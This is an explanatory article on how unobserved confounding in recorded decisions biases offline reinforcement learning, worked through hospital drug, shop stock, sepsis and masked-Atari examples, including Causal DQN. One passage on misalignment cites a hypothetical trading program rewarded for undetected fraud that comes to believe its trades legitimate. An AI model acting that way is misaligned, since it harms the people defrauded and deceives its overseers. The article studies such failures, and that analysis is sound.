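# Why confounding in training data can make learned policies unsafe or misaligned

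## Learning from recorded decisions, and what a confounder is

A confounder is a factor that influences both the choice of an action and its result. It can mislead anyone who judges an action from the records of people who chose to take it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Experienced doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient's condition is severe, and severe conditions tend to end badly whatever the doctor does. In the hospital's records, aggressive treatment is therefore associated with poor outcomes, even if it helps.

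Statisticians have worked on confounding for about a century. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because many systems learn how to act from records of decisions made by people or other machines, such as treatments in hospital files or the manoeuvres of human drivers. If the record omits a confounder, meaning something that influenced both the decisions and their results, the system can misestimate what its own actions would do, and act on that estimate. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), a paper on robot control, lists among the consequences safety problems and alignment problems, in which what a system does differs from what its designers want.

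### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the field's terms with a shop's stockroom. Each day the manager checks how full the stockroom is, decides whether to order goods, and makes some profit. The level of stock is the state, S, ordering or not ordering is the action, X, and the profit is the reward, Y. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "order whenever the stockroom is less than half full". A policy may also involve chance, such as ordering with probability 0.7.

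Today's order affects tomorrow's stock, so the action with the best profit today need not be the best choice. Researchers therefore compare actions by their value, which is the total reward expected from a situation, an action or a whole policy. They usually give later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

value = the expected total of Y₀ + γY₁ + γ²Y₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a profit of 100 tomorrow counts as 90 today. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

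A computer program can learn a good policy for the shop in two ways. It can place orders itself and adjust them based on the profits, or it can study the manager's old ledgers. Learning from the ledgers is called off-policy learning. The manager's habits are the behaviour policy that produced the data, and the program uses that data to derive a different rule, the learned policy. Off-policy evaluation means estimating from the ledgers how well a new rule would do, without running it. Learning from records is attractive when experiments are dangerous or expensive. Researchers may not assign people to smoke, for example, and Bareinboim and colleagues cite a survey of trials for drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016, with a median cost of $41,117 per patient.

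### Seeing an action and imposing it

Suppose the shop's manager reads the local newspaper and orders extra goods before a street festival. The festival also brings customers. The ledger has columns for stock, orders and profit, and none for festivals. Days with an order will look profitable in it, partly because of the orders and partly because of the crowds, and the columns offer no way to divide the credit. The festival is an unobserved confounder: a factor missing from the learner's data that influenced both the recorded action and what followed. In a causal diagram, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, U stands for the hidden factor:

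```
   In the record            When the action is imposed

         U                             U
       ↙   ↘                             ↘
      X  →  Y                       X  →  Y
```

The right-hand diagram shows an intervention, which is the situation that matters to anyone who wants to use a new policy. An intervention, written do(x), sets the action to x from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as removing every causal influence on the action and leaving the rest of the process intact. P(y | x) is the probability of profit y among the days on which the manager ordered, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of profit y if someone required an order regardless of the newspaper.

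The gap between these two has an exact source. Within a given state s, both are averages over the possible values u of the hidden factor:

P(y | s, x) = Σᵤ P(y | s, x, u) · P(u | s, x)

P(y | s, do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | s, x, u) · P(u | s)

Both lines use the same effect of the action under each hidden condition, P(y | s, x, u), but they weight the conditions differently. The first line weights festivals by their frequency on days with an order, which is very high, and the second by their overall frequency. Confounding bias is the resulting gap between what follows an action in the record and what the action would cause if the learner chose it.

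The bias can make a treatment look worse than it is, as in the medical example, or better. Bareinboim and colleagues mention physicians who prescribe a new drug mostly to patients with access to good care, which makes the drug look better than it is. Driving records are also prone to confounding. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) point out in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that unrecorded road or weather conditions may affect both a driver's decision to brake and the chance of an accident.

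### Why a learner's own trials escape the problem

The classic remedy, randomisation, comes from farming. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher wanted to know how much certain pesticides improved crops. Farmers tended to apply them to their best land, so the treated plots benefited from better soil as well as from the pesticide. Fisher's solution was to assign the pesticide to plots at random, regardless of soil quality, so that treated and untreated plots would have the same mix of good and bad soil, apart from chance differences. In the notation above, randomisation makes P(u | s, x) equal to P(u | s), so the two averages are equal.

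A program that learns by placing its own orders is also protected from confounding, even if it doesn't choose them purely at random. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the data are free of unobserved confounding whenever the actions follow a policy whose inputs the learner has on record, because no hidden factor can then influence the choice. The learner can also reuse such data to evaluate policies it never ran. Old data from a different policy are therefore harmless in themselves. Problems arise when the person or machine that made the recorded decisions acted on information missing from the record, as human decision-makers nearly always do.

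### The assumption inside ordinary Q-learning

Most off-policy methods assume that this problem does not arise. The assumption is usually called "no unmeasured confounding", and Bareinboim and colleagues divide it into two conditions. First, the history available to the learner must include every measured factor that shaped the recorded action. Second, anything else that influenced the action must be noise unrelated to the noise in rewards and later states. If both hold, P(y | s, x) equals P(y | s, do(x)), and the learner may treat the recorded data as if they came from an experiment.

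Whether the assumption holds depends on the learner as well as the record. In one of their examples, a clinic's physicians choose treatments by the patient's age, and then a privacy rule removes age from the data. Nothing has changed in the clinic, but age is now an unobserved confounder for a learner that could previously have accounted for it.

Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, shows where the assumption enters. The algorithm stores an estimate Q(s, x) of the value of each action in each state, in a table or, in the version called a deep Q-network, in a neural network. Each line of the record holds a state s, an action x, a reward y and the next state s′. For each line the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, x) some way towards

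y + γ · max Q(s′, x′)

that is, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best action x′ available next. Over many lines these targets average out according to the frequencies in the record, P(y | s, x) and P(s′ | s, x). But the Bellman equation, which defines the correct values and which the update imitates, calls for P(y | s, do(x)) and P(s′ | s, do(x)), a point that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes explicitly. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write out the substitution as a pair of equations: the true transition and reward probabilities on one side, the recorded frequencies on the other. The equals sign between them is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Users of Q-learning seldom state it, because the standard Markov decision process describes a learner that acts for itself, and for such a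 learner it is true.

Other methods use the same equation. Inverse propensity weighting, a common technique for off-policy evaluation, multiplies each recorded reward by the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the clinic example, both this technique and the value-based calculation estimate a recovery rate of 0 for one of the treatments, although giving that treatment to everyone would cure 40 per cent. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such errors arise because standard estimators cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the influence of the confounder. Building a simulator from the record and planning inside it does not help either. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) calls conventional methods of that kind "fundamentally inconsistent" on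 confounded data, which in statistics means that their estimates do not approach the truth as the data grow.

### The confounded Markov decision process

To study the problem over many decisions in a row, researchers add the hidden factor to the standard model. The result is the confounded Markov decision process. In the version that Li and colleagues use, each step t begins with a random draw of hidden noise Uₜ, and three functions do the rest:

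```
   action       Xₜ   ←  f_X(Sₜ, Uₜ)
   reward       Yₜ   ←  f_Y(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ)
   next state   Sₜ₊₁ ←  f_S(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ)
```

The same Uₜ appears in all three lines. The function f_X is the behaviour policy, and the learner receives only the states, actions and rewards. Deployment replaces the first line with the learned policy π(x | s), which takes only the state as input. The other two lines stay the same, so the hidden noise still affects rewards and later states but no longer affects the action.

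Confounding occurs when the demonstrator acted on information that the learner lacks. Juliani and colleagues describe how this happens in robotics, where engineers collect data in a controlled setting with many sensors, then deploy a robot with fewer. If the demonstrator could observe only what the learner can, the recorded actions contain no information about the hidden part of the surroundings beyond what is already in the learner's data. The learner's inability to observe part of its surroundings is then a separate problem, modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process.

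The model also simplifies real cases by drawing fresh noise at every step, whereas a patient's genes or chronic illness persist from one decision to the next. Persistent hidden factors require a broader class of models that is harder to work with, in which the current state no longer summarizes the past.

### Why more data do not help

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine it uniquely. In a confounded Markov decision process, the effects of actions are generally not identifiable. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every environment of this form there is another with the same recorded probabilities of rewards and next states, in which the actions have different effects.

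Two shops can have identical ledgers even though the best ordering policy for one is the worst for the other. In this imaginary example, both stockrooms are half full every evening, both managers order on half the days, and both ledgers record a profit of 300 on each day with an order and 100 on each day without. The manager of shop A decides by tossing a coin, and each order causes the extra 200 in profit. The manager of shop B orders on festival days out of habit, and each order reduces profit by 50. Festival days in shop B earn 300 with an order but would earn 350 without one, and ordinary days earn 100 without an order but would earn 50 with one. Ordering every day would therefore earn 300 a day in shop A but an average of 175 in shop B, while never ordering would earn 100 a day in shop A and an average of 225 in shop B.

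More ledgers of the same kind would only make the figures 300 and 100 more certain. For the same reason, no test on these columns can reveal whether the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds. To address the confounding, the manager could add a column for festivals. The program could then estimate the effect of ordering separately for festival days and ordinary days, and average the two, weighted by how common each kind of day is. Alternatively, someone could run a trial. An analyst could also make further assumptions, for example about a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one, or settle for a range of possible values instead of a single number.

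### Thin data and changed circumstances

Learned policies fail for other reasons too, and the remedies differ. Liao and colleagues separate confounding from two faults that often accompany it.

Poor coverage, a separate problem from confounding, means having too few examples of some action in some state. If the manager never ordered with a full stockroom, the ledger holds no evidence about the results of doing so. Off-policy methods need every relevant action to have had some chance of occurring in the record, a condition called positivity, and enough examples to estimate its results. More varied data fix poor coverage, and many algorithms guard against it by giving rarely tried actions low scores. This does little against confounding, since the misleading action may be the most common one in the record. Juliani and colleagues call the two issues "orthogonal". Shop B's ledger is confounded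 even though it has as many days with an order as without, while a randomised trial with ten patients has no confounding but far too little data.

The other fault is distribution shift, in which the situations a policy encounters in use differ from those in training. Liao and colleagues distinguish a change in how often situations occur from a change in the effects of actions. If a shop moves to a street where the stockroom empties faster, the best action for each level of stock may stay the same, but the old ledger may contain few examples of the levels that are now common. If customers on the new street want different goods, what the policy learned from the ledger can be wrong. A learned policy can also cause a shift itself when its choices lead to states that the manager seldom reached.

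Confounding can make a policy fail even when the shop, its customers and the festival calendar stay the same, because deployment breaks the link between the hidden factor and the action. A shift in what customers buy can look the same from outside, since in both cases a policy that scored well on old data does badly in use. Retraining on this year's ledgers may fix the shift, but if the same manager kept those ledgers and still read the newspaper, the new data is confounded too.

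## How a biased estimate becomes a harmful policy

Suppose a hospital wants a program to decide which patients with a certain disease should receive a drug. The program learns from the files of 2,000 past patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctors judged severity at the bedside but didn't write it down. They gave the drug to 90 per cent of the severe patients and 10 per cent of the mild ones. The drug improves the chance of survival in both groups, from 0.30 to 0.50 in severe cases and from 0.90 to 0.95 in mild ones.

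| Patients | Number | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with drug | 900 | 450 | 0.50 |
| Severe, without drug | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Mild, with drug | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Mild, without drug | 900 | 810 | 0.90 |
| **All with drug** | 1,000 | 545 | 0.545 |
| **All without drug** | 1,000 | 840 | 0.84 |

The program has only the last two rows, in which the drug seems to lower survival by almost 30 percentage points, although it raises survival in both groups. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens here because nine in ten of the patients on the drug were severely ill, compared with half of all patients.

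```
           In the record                      If everyone gets the same

Drug       0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545    0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725
No drug    0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.84     0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60
```

A program that maximises survival on these figures gives the drug to nobody. The predicted survival rate is 0.84, but the actual rate is 0.60. The doctors achieved 0.6925, and treating everyone would achieve 0.725. Over the next 2,000 patients, the learned policy would result in 185 more deaths than the doctors' decisions and 250 more than treating everyone.

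### The safety check shares the fault

A careful hospital would check the program's forecast with an off-policy evaluation before relying on it, typically using inverse propensity weighting (also known as importance weighting). Half the patients in the files went without the drug, so the evaluator estimates the doctors' probability of withholding it at 0.5. The new policy withholds it with probability 1, so each patient without the drug gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and each patient with it gets a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate is 2 × 840 ÷ 2,000 = 0.84, the same wrong figure as before.

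The formula is sound, but the probability of 0.5 is wrong for every patient. The doctors withheld the drug from severe patients with probability 0.1 and from mild patients with probability 0.9. If the files included severity, each of the 30 severe survivors without the drug would count 10 times, and each of the 810 mild survivors 1.11 times. The estimate would then be 1,200 out of 2,000, or 0.60, which is correct.

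Other routine tests would also pass. If the hospital checks the program's forecasts against a held-out tenth of the files, survival without the drug will again be about 0.84, since the same doctors made those decisions. If the evaluator tests the weighting method on a policy that gives the drug to half the patients, as the doctors did, the method will return exactly the hospital's real survival rate, 0.6925, which might look like proof that it works.

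A better formula cannot solve the problem, because the same data fit worlds in which the policy has different values. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) calculate how large the difference can be in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*. If nothing limits how strongly the hidden factor influenced the decisions, the difference can cover almost the whole range of possible values. For a process of ten decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, it can reach 9.8 out of 10. They warn that conventional methods may have "disastrous effects" in health care and education.

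### Copying the doctors instead

Instead of trying to improve on the doctors' decisions, the hospital might train a program to imitate them. Without severity in the files, behavioural cloning can learn only that the doctors gave the drug half the time. The clone therefore gives it to half the patients at random, and survival is 0.5 × 0.725 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.6625. This is 0.03 below the doctors' rate, although the clone uses just as much of the drug. The clone does worse because it can't direct the drug to severe patients, whose chance of survival rises by 0.20 with treatment, compared with only 0.05 for mild patients.

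| Policy | Survival estimated from the record | Actual survival |
|---|---|---|
| Drug for nobody | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Drug for a random half (the clone) | 0.6925 | 0.6625 |
| Drug for everybody | 0.545 | 0.725 |

The estimates rank these three policies in the reverse of their true order. Cloning does less damage than optimisation here because it stays halfway between the two extremes instead of moving to the one with the best estimated outcome.

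Imitation can fail more seriously when the missing information explains why doctors stopped treating a patient. Liao and colleagues mention patients who move to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure. If the records omit this context, a learned policy may copy the withdrawal of treatment without the reason for it and make unsafe recommendations.

### When bias changes the decision

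A biased estimate does no harm as long as the best action still comes out on top. Suppose the doctors in the example had distinguished less sharply between severe and mild patients:

| Share of severe / mild patients given the drug | Recorded survival with drug | Recorded survival without | Program's choice | Resulting survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.725 | 0.60 | Drug | 0.725 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 | Drug | 0.725 |
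| 70% / 30% | 0.635 | 0.72 | No drug | 0.60 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.545 | 0.84 | No drug | 0.60 |

When the doctors treat 60 per cent of severe patients and 40 per cent of mild ones, both estimates are biased, but the program still chooses correctly. Once they treat more than about 62 per cent of severe patients and less than 38 per cent of mild ones, the estimates switch order and the program does the full amount of harm. The better the doctors are at picking out the patients who need the drug most, the more misleading their files become for a learner that has no data on severity. In a simulation, da Costa Cunha and colleagues likewise found that an ordinary offline policy received less reward as they strengthened the confounding, while a policy that also used a noisy measurement of the hidden factor continued to receive high reward.

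The condition for harm can be written in general form. Let V(x) be the true value of an action x and b(x) the bias in its estimate, so that the learner maximises V(x) + b(x). If it chooses x̂ although x* is the best action, then V(x̂) + b(x̂) must be at least V(x*) + b(x*). Rearranging gives

V(x*) − V(x̂) ≤ b(x̂) − b(x*)

The left side is the loss from the wrong choice, and it can't exceed the difference between the two biases. In the hospital, the estimate for withholding the drug is 0.24 too high and the estimate for giving it is 0.18 too low. The difference of 0.42 is far more than the drug's true advantage of 0.125, so the policy wrongly withholds the drug.

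Confounding can do more harm when a program optimises over many actions. Imagine ten equally good drugs, one of which doctors reserve for patients who are nearly well. That drug will have the best survival rate in the records, so the program will prescribe it to everyone. The more options there are, the greater the chance that at least one is badly overestimated, and a program that maximises estimated value will pick it. Random error has a similar effect when data are scarce. Liao and colleagues point out that estimation error can grow when optimisation favours actions with few examples. More examples would fix the random error but not the confounding, because doctors would still be giving that one drug to patients who are nearly well.

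### More records, more confidence

If the files contain 1,000 patients who went without the drug, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their survival rate is 0.817 to 0.863. With 100,000, it narrows to 0.838 to 0.842. The true survival rate under a policy of withholding the drug is 0.60, far outside both intervals. A cautious program that compared the lower ends of the intervals would also withhold the drug, because the lower end for patients who received it is about 0.51.

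*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche et al., 2023) divides the uncertainty about a policy's value into three parts: chance in the outcomes, the limited amount of data, and "delphic" uncertainty, which the interval leaves out. Delphic uncertainty is how much the policy's value varies across all the possible worlds that fit the recorded data equally well, and more data cannot reduce it.

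Pace and colleagues propose training several models on the same data, each describing a different world that could have produced it, and lowering the estimated value of any action for which the models' estimates differ. This makes the learner more cautious where confounding could matter, but it does not show which world is real, and in practice the models cover only some of the possibilities.

### A parallel in intensive care

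A problem similar to the hospital example has appeared in real medical data. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained a program on 21,189 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program grouped patients into a limited number of states based on their measurements and learned when to give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Liu and colleagues found that if one state contains patients who respond differently to treatment, the program recommends too little treatment. Healthier patients in that state receive less treatment and also do better, which makes low doses look beneficial.

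The doctors' behaviour is evidence of the hidden differences. Among patients whom the ordinary grouping placed in the same state, doctors gave much higher vasopressor doses to those in septic shock. The doctors were therefore acting on information the states left out. Unlike severity in the invented hospital, this information was in the files, so the researchers could regroup the patients by the measurements most closely related to treatment and survival. The difference in doses within states then shrank.

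The study does not show harm, because nobody treated patients according to the learned policy. Some confounding may also have remained after the regrouping. Even with the improved states, the estimated value of giving no vasopressors and hardly any fluid did not differ significantly from that of the doctors' actual care. This could be because sicker patients received more treatment or because much of that treatment had no real benefit, and it is impossible to tell which from the records alone.

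### Unsafe, misaligned or merely mistaken

Two claims about confounding appear in the literature, often together. The safety claim is that a learned policy can do harm its designers did not foresee. The hospital example shows how this can happen but, because it is invented, not how often. The alignment claim is that the policy competently pursues something other than what its designers wanted.

Juliani and colleagues mention a "safety/alignment issue" in a single sentence of background. Li and colleagues go further in their conclusion, arguing that larger models and datasets do not improve performance if the data are confounded, and may amplify biases and produce policies that are "efficient yet misaligned". Their main experiments, on video games, do not test this. All the learners trained for the same 1 million steps, and the ordinary ones that used confounded data played badly, which is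 not an example of efficient misalignment. The remark about scale does follow from the theory, in the sense that extra data do not remove the bias.

The hospital's program doesn't support the alignment claim either, at least in a strict sense. It has the same goal as the hospital, patient survival, and its error is a wrong estimate of the drug's effect. If someone added severity to the files without changing the goal, the program would give the drug to everyone, whereas a program whose goal was to save money on drugs would still withhold it.

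Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report that they later replaced with a paper on reward tampering, put this distinction into a formula:

value to the designers ≥ success at the system's own goal − misalignment

Misalignment here is the expected difference between the system's goal and the designers' goal, given how the system behaves. For the hospital's program that difference is zero, because its value to the designers equals its success at its own goal, a survival rate of 0.60. The whole shortfall of 0.125 is therefore a failure of competence. But Everitt and Hutter also observe, when discussing another kind of failure, that the same agent can sometimes be described as either incompetent or misaligned, since different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. Someone who saw only the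 program's prescriptions could not tell whether it had a false belief about the drug or a goal of saving money.

Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment leads to the same verdict on the hospital. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. It uses "knowingly" very broadly, to cover any reason within the system or its training process that the designers would not endorse. It calls the harm a mistake if it depends on facts about the outside world that the system never received. One of its examples is a medical system with access only to digital records, while the staff pass on key information by word of mouth. The hospital's program fits that description. An overseer who could inspect everything behind its decision would find the figures 0.545 and 0.84,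 and might well approve the decision.

The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because Shah and colleagues count some false beliefs as misalignment. They describe a trading program that earns rewards for profitable fraud and penalties only when someone catches it. Such training might select for a program that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. The developers' feedback favoured that false belief, whereas nothing in the hospital's goal favours a false belief about the drug. The hospital's program would drop its belief if it had the missing column.

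The alignment claim is more convincing when the goal itself comes from confounded data. The clone, for example, is trained to reproduce the doctors' choices as they appear in the files, not to help patients survive. It reproduces those choices as well as any program could, while more patients die. If developers instead derive a reward from human judgements that hidden factors influenced, the reward itself is wrong, and a policy that understood the world better would only pursue the wrong goal more effectively. An intermediate case arises in algorithms that train one neural network to estimate values and a second to choose actions that score well on those estimates. The second network then competently pursues a biased target, although the system as a whole still has the right goal and a false belief.

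The classification affects the choice of remedy. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes less likely than severe harm from misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already deals with mistakes. They recommend more capable systems, automatic checks on each action before it takes effect, and deployment in stages with thorough testing. Confounding weakens some of these defences. Tests on the old files return 0.84, and so would an automatic check based on them. A more capable program still could not work out the drug's effect from those files, but it would help if it had enough medical knowledge to infer that sicker patients may have received the drug, and requested data on severity. Staged deployment works only if experience corrects the error.

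### Whether experience corrects the error

In the hospital, a program that updates its estimates from its own results never corrects its policy. After deployment, it observes a survival rate of 0.60 and lowers its estimate for withholding the drug from 0.84 to match. Its estimate for giving the drug stays at 0.545 because it never gives the drug and so gets no new data on it. Since 0.60 is still higher than 0.545, it keeps withholding the drug.

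The program can correct its error by giving the drug to some patients at random. If it does so for one patient in ten, those patients survive at a rate of 0.725, and anyone who looks at the new patients separately will soon see the error. But if the program adds the new results to the old files, the 2,000 misleading cases keep biasing its averages. It then needs about 8,500 new patients before the averages favour the drug, and by that time about 960 more people have died than if everyone had received it. Giving the drug at random also amounts to running a randomised trial, and hospitals often use old files to avoid running one.

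In a video game, such failures only waste time. Li and colleagues report that a learner playing for itself with part of the screen masked usually began to improve after about 3 million steps, so it did learn from experience, though slowly. Adding old data does not necessarily speed up learning. Juliani and colleagues found that with ordinary methods, confounded recordings of a skilled demonstrator did not help a simulated hopping robot that lacked one of the demonstrator's sensors.

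Doctors who overrule the program can make its data confounded again. Suppose they give the drug to half of the severe patients against its advice, which saves 100 lives among 2,000 new patients. Only severe patients now receive the drug, so survival is 0.50 with it and 0.70 (1,050 out of 1,500) without it. The program's new data again make withholding the drug look better, even though the doctors improved a patient's chances each time they overruled the program.

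The staff might also notice that something is wrong, since 0.60 is so far below the forecast, but that depends on what they monitor. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies models that predict a patient's outcome to guide treatment. In its main example, a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage disease decides to reserve it for those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, although they are the ones who benefit from it. They die sooner, as the model predicted. The policy therefore harms patients while improving a standard measure of the model's quality, its ability to separate patients who survive from those who don't.

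The centre in this example used to treat everyone, so no hidden factor influenced treatment. The result concerns monitoring rather than confounding, but it is still relevant to the hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in this measure can accompany harm or benefit, depending on whether the clinic previously treated everyone or no one. They also prove that if a model's predicted probabilities are accurate both before and after deployment, deploying it did not change patients' outcomes. A gap between predicted and actual outcomes can therefore accompany a beneficial policy as well as a harmful one. The hospital would do better to compare overall survival before and after the program took over. Survival fell from 0.6925 to 0.60, but to attribute that fall to the program, the hospital would have to rule out that its new patients were more severely ill, and its files contain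 no measure of severity.

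## Game-playing and robot control: learning from a player who sees more

Researchers can rerun a video game to test what a program has learned, whereas the hospital could not rerun history to check its program's forecast. In twelve Atari games, Li and colleagues hid part of the screen from a program, trained it on the play of an expert that saw everything, and then let the program play and counted its points. Their main example is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points.

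The expert, or demonstrator, is a neural network that had already learned to play Pong and beats the game's built-in opponent by 20.8 points on average. Li and colleagues mapped which parts of the screen influenced its moves and found that the opponent's paddle and the scoreboard regularly did. They then covered both with a grey mask and gave the learner only the masked screen.

Masking the opponent's position makes it an unobserved confounder. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and can't get back in time. Centre shots look better in the masked data than they are, and a learner that doesn't correct for this will also play them when the opponent is standing in the middle.

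An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) trained on the masked demonstrations lost by 20.8 points on average, about as badly as a player that moves at random. Li and colleagues' method, Causal DQN, which used the same kind of data and network, won by 21.0, the largest margin possible.

### A lower bound on the value of an action

Causal DQN estimates the lowest value that an action could have, given the data. Consider a single decision first. In some state s, the demonstrator took action x on some occasions and did something else on the others. If someone had imposed x every time, the expected reward would be an average over both groups of occasions:

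```
E[Y | s, do(x)]  =  P(x | s) · E[Y | s, x]  +  P(¬x | s) · (unknown)
```

P(x | s) is the share of occasions in state s on which the demonstrator chose x. Imposing x would have changed nothing on those occasions, so the recorded average reward, E[Y | s, x], is correct for them whatever the hidden factor was. The data contain no information about the average reward x would have earned on the remaining share, P(¬x | s).

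If rewards always lie between a and b, however, the unknown average must too. Replacing it with a gives the lowest possible value of x, and replacing it with b gives the highest. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow x to a range but don't determine its exact value. The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this type around 1990.

In a game, an action also leads to a next state s′, which affects later rewards. The same reasoning applies. For the share P(x | s), the learner can trust the recorded next states, and for the rest it assumes that x would have led to the worst state there is. Writing L(s, x) for the lower bound and r(s, x) for the recorded average reward, the result is the causal Bellman equation:

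```
L(s, x)  =  P(x | s)  · [ r(s, x) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, x) · max L(s′, x′) ]
          + P(¬x | s) · [ a + γ · min max L(s′, x′) ]
```

The first line is the ordinary Bellman equation, weighted by how often the demonstrator took the action. In the second line, "max" selects the best action in each state, and "min" then selects the worst state. Li and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution, which never exceeds the true value of acting optimally after x. The proof assumes that every action has some chance of occurring in every state.

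Causal DQN makes a small change to ordinary Q-learning, which uses each line of the record to update its estimate for the action the demonstrator took. Causal DQN makes this update too, but also moves its estimates for all the other actions towards the worst case. In practice, it finds the worst state by sampling states at random and taking the one with the lowest estimate.

A made-up example shows how this could help in Pong. Suppose that in some masked state the demonstrator aims for a corner 80 per cent of the time and wins 90 per cent of those points, and aims for the centre the other 20 per cent of the time and wins all of those. If a won point counts as 1 and a lost point as 0, ordinary Q-learning values the corner at 0.90 and the centre at 1.00, so it aims for the centre. Causal DQN uses the lower bounds, which are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the corner and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for the centre,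 so it aims for the corner. In the actual game, Causal DQN also learned to place the ball in the corners, where the built-in opponent fails to return it.

### The same bound in the hospital

The bound doesn't always favour the better action. In the hospital example, half the patients received the drug, and their survival rate was 0.545. Giving the drug to everyone would result in a survival rate of 0.5 × 0.545 = 0.2725 if none of the other patients survived with it, and 0.2725 + 0.5 = 0.7725 if all of them did. By the same calculation, the lowest possible rate for withholding the drug from everyone is 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42.

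| Policy | Lowest possible survival | Highest possible survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for everybody | 0.2725 | 0.7725 | 0.725 |
| Drug for nobody | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Both ranges contain the true figure, but a program that picks the action with the higher lower bound still makes the same mistake of withholding the drug. The bound correctly guarantees that this policy has a survival rate of at least 0.42, which is of little use to the hospital because its doctors already achieve 0.6925.

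No amount of data would separate the two ranges. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lower bound for an action can't exceed the share of cases in which the doctors chose it. The upper bound for any alternative is at least the share of cases in which they did not choose that alternative, and those cases include all the ones in which they chose the first action. The ranges for two actions therefore always overlap or touch, so such bounds can never prove that one action is better than another. Narrower ranges require a further assumption, such as a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the decisions.

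Rearranging the equation shows what Causal DQN actually prefers. If w stands for the worst case in the second line, then

L(s, x) = w + P(x | s) · (recorded value − w)

An action scores well if its recorded results are good and the demonstrator chose it often. The hospital's doctors chose both treatments equally often, so the treatments' scores differed only because of the misleading recorded results. In the invented Pong case, the demonstrator's usual shot was also good for a player who can't see the opponent, and the demonstrator chose it often enough to outweigh the bias in the recorded results.

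### Twelve masked games

Li and colleagues trained each learner for a million steps and averaged the results over five runs. Apart from Causal DQN, they tested an ordinary DQN on the demonstrator's play, a version of it with a memory, and an ordinary DQN that saw the masked screen but chose its own moves. Six of the games give an idea of the results:

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN, demonstrator's play | DQN, own play | Causal DQN |
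|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | Gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| ChopperCommand | Radar map, score, lives | 1,280 | 1,076 | 1,192 | 1,658 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 1,412 | 282 | 237 | 980 |
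| **Mean of all 12, relative to demonstrator** | | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

Causal DQN outscored every other learner in all twelve games. It also beat the demonstrator in seven, though by less than 1 per cent in Pong and Qbert. It often adapted its play to what it could see. In Gopher, the player protects carrots from an animal that digs tunnels. The demonstrator follows the animal underground, while Causal DQN waits near the centre and moves when the gopher starts to dig out. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on distracting on-screen details that the mask removed.

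### Other explanations for the scores

The ordinary DQN's failure on the demonstrator's play is weak evidence that confounding was the cause. The DQN that chose its own moves had no confounding in its data, and it reached only 0.13. Such a learner needs about 3 million steps before it starts to improve, so a million steps were too few for ordinary DQN in these games even without confounding.

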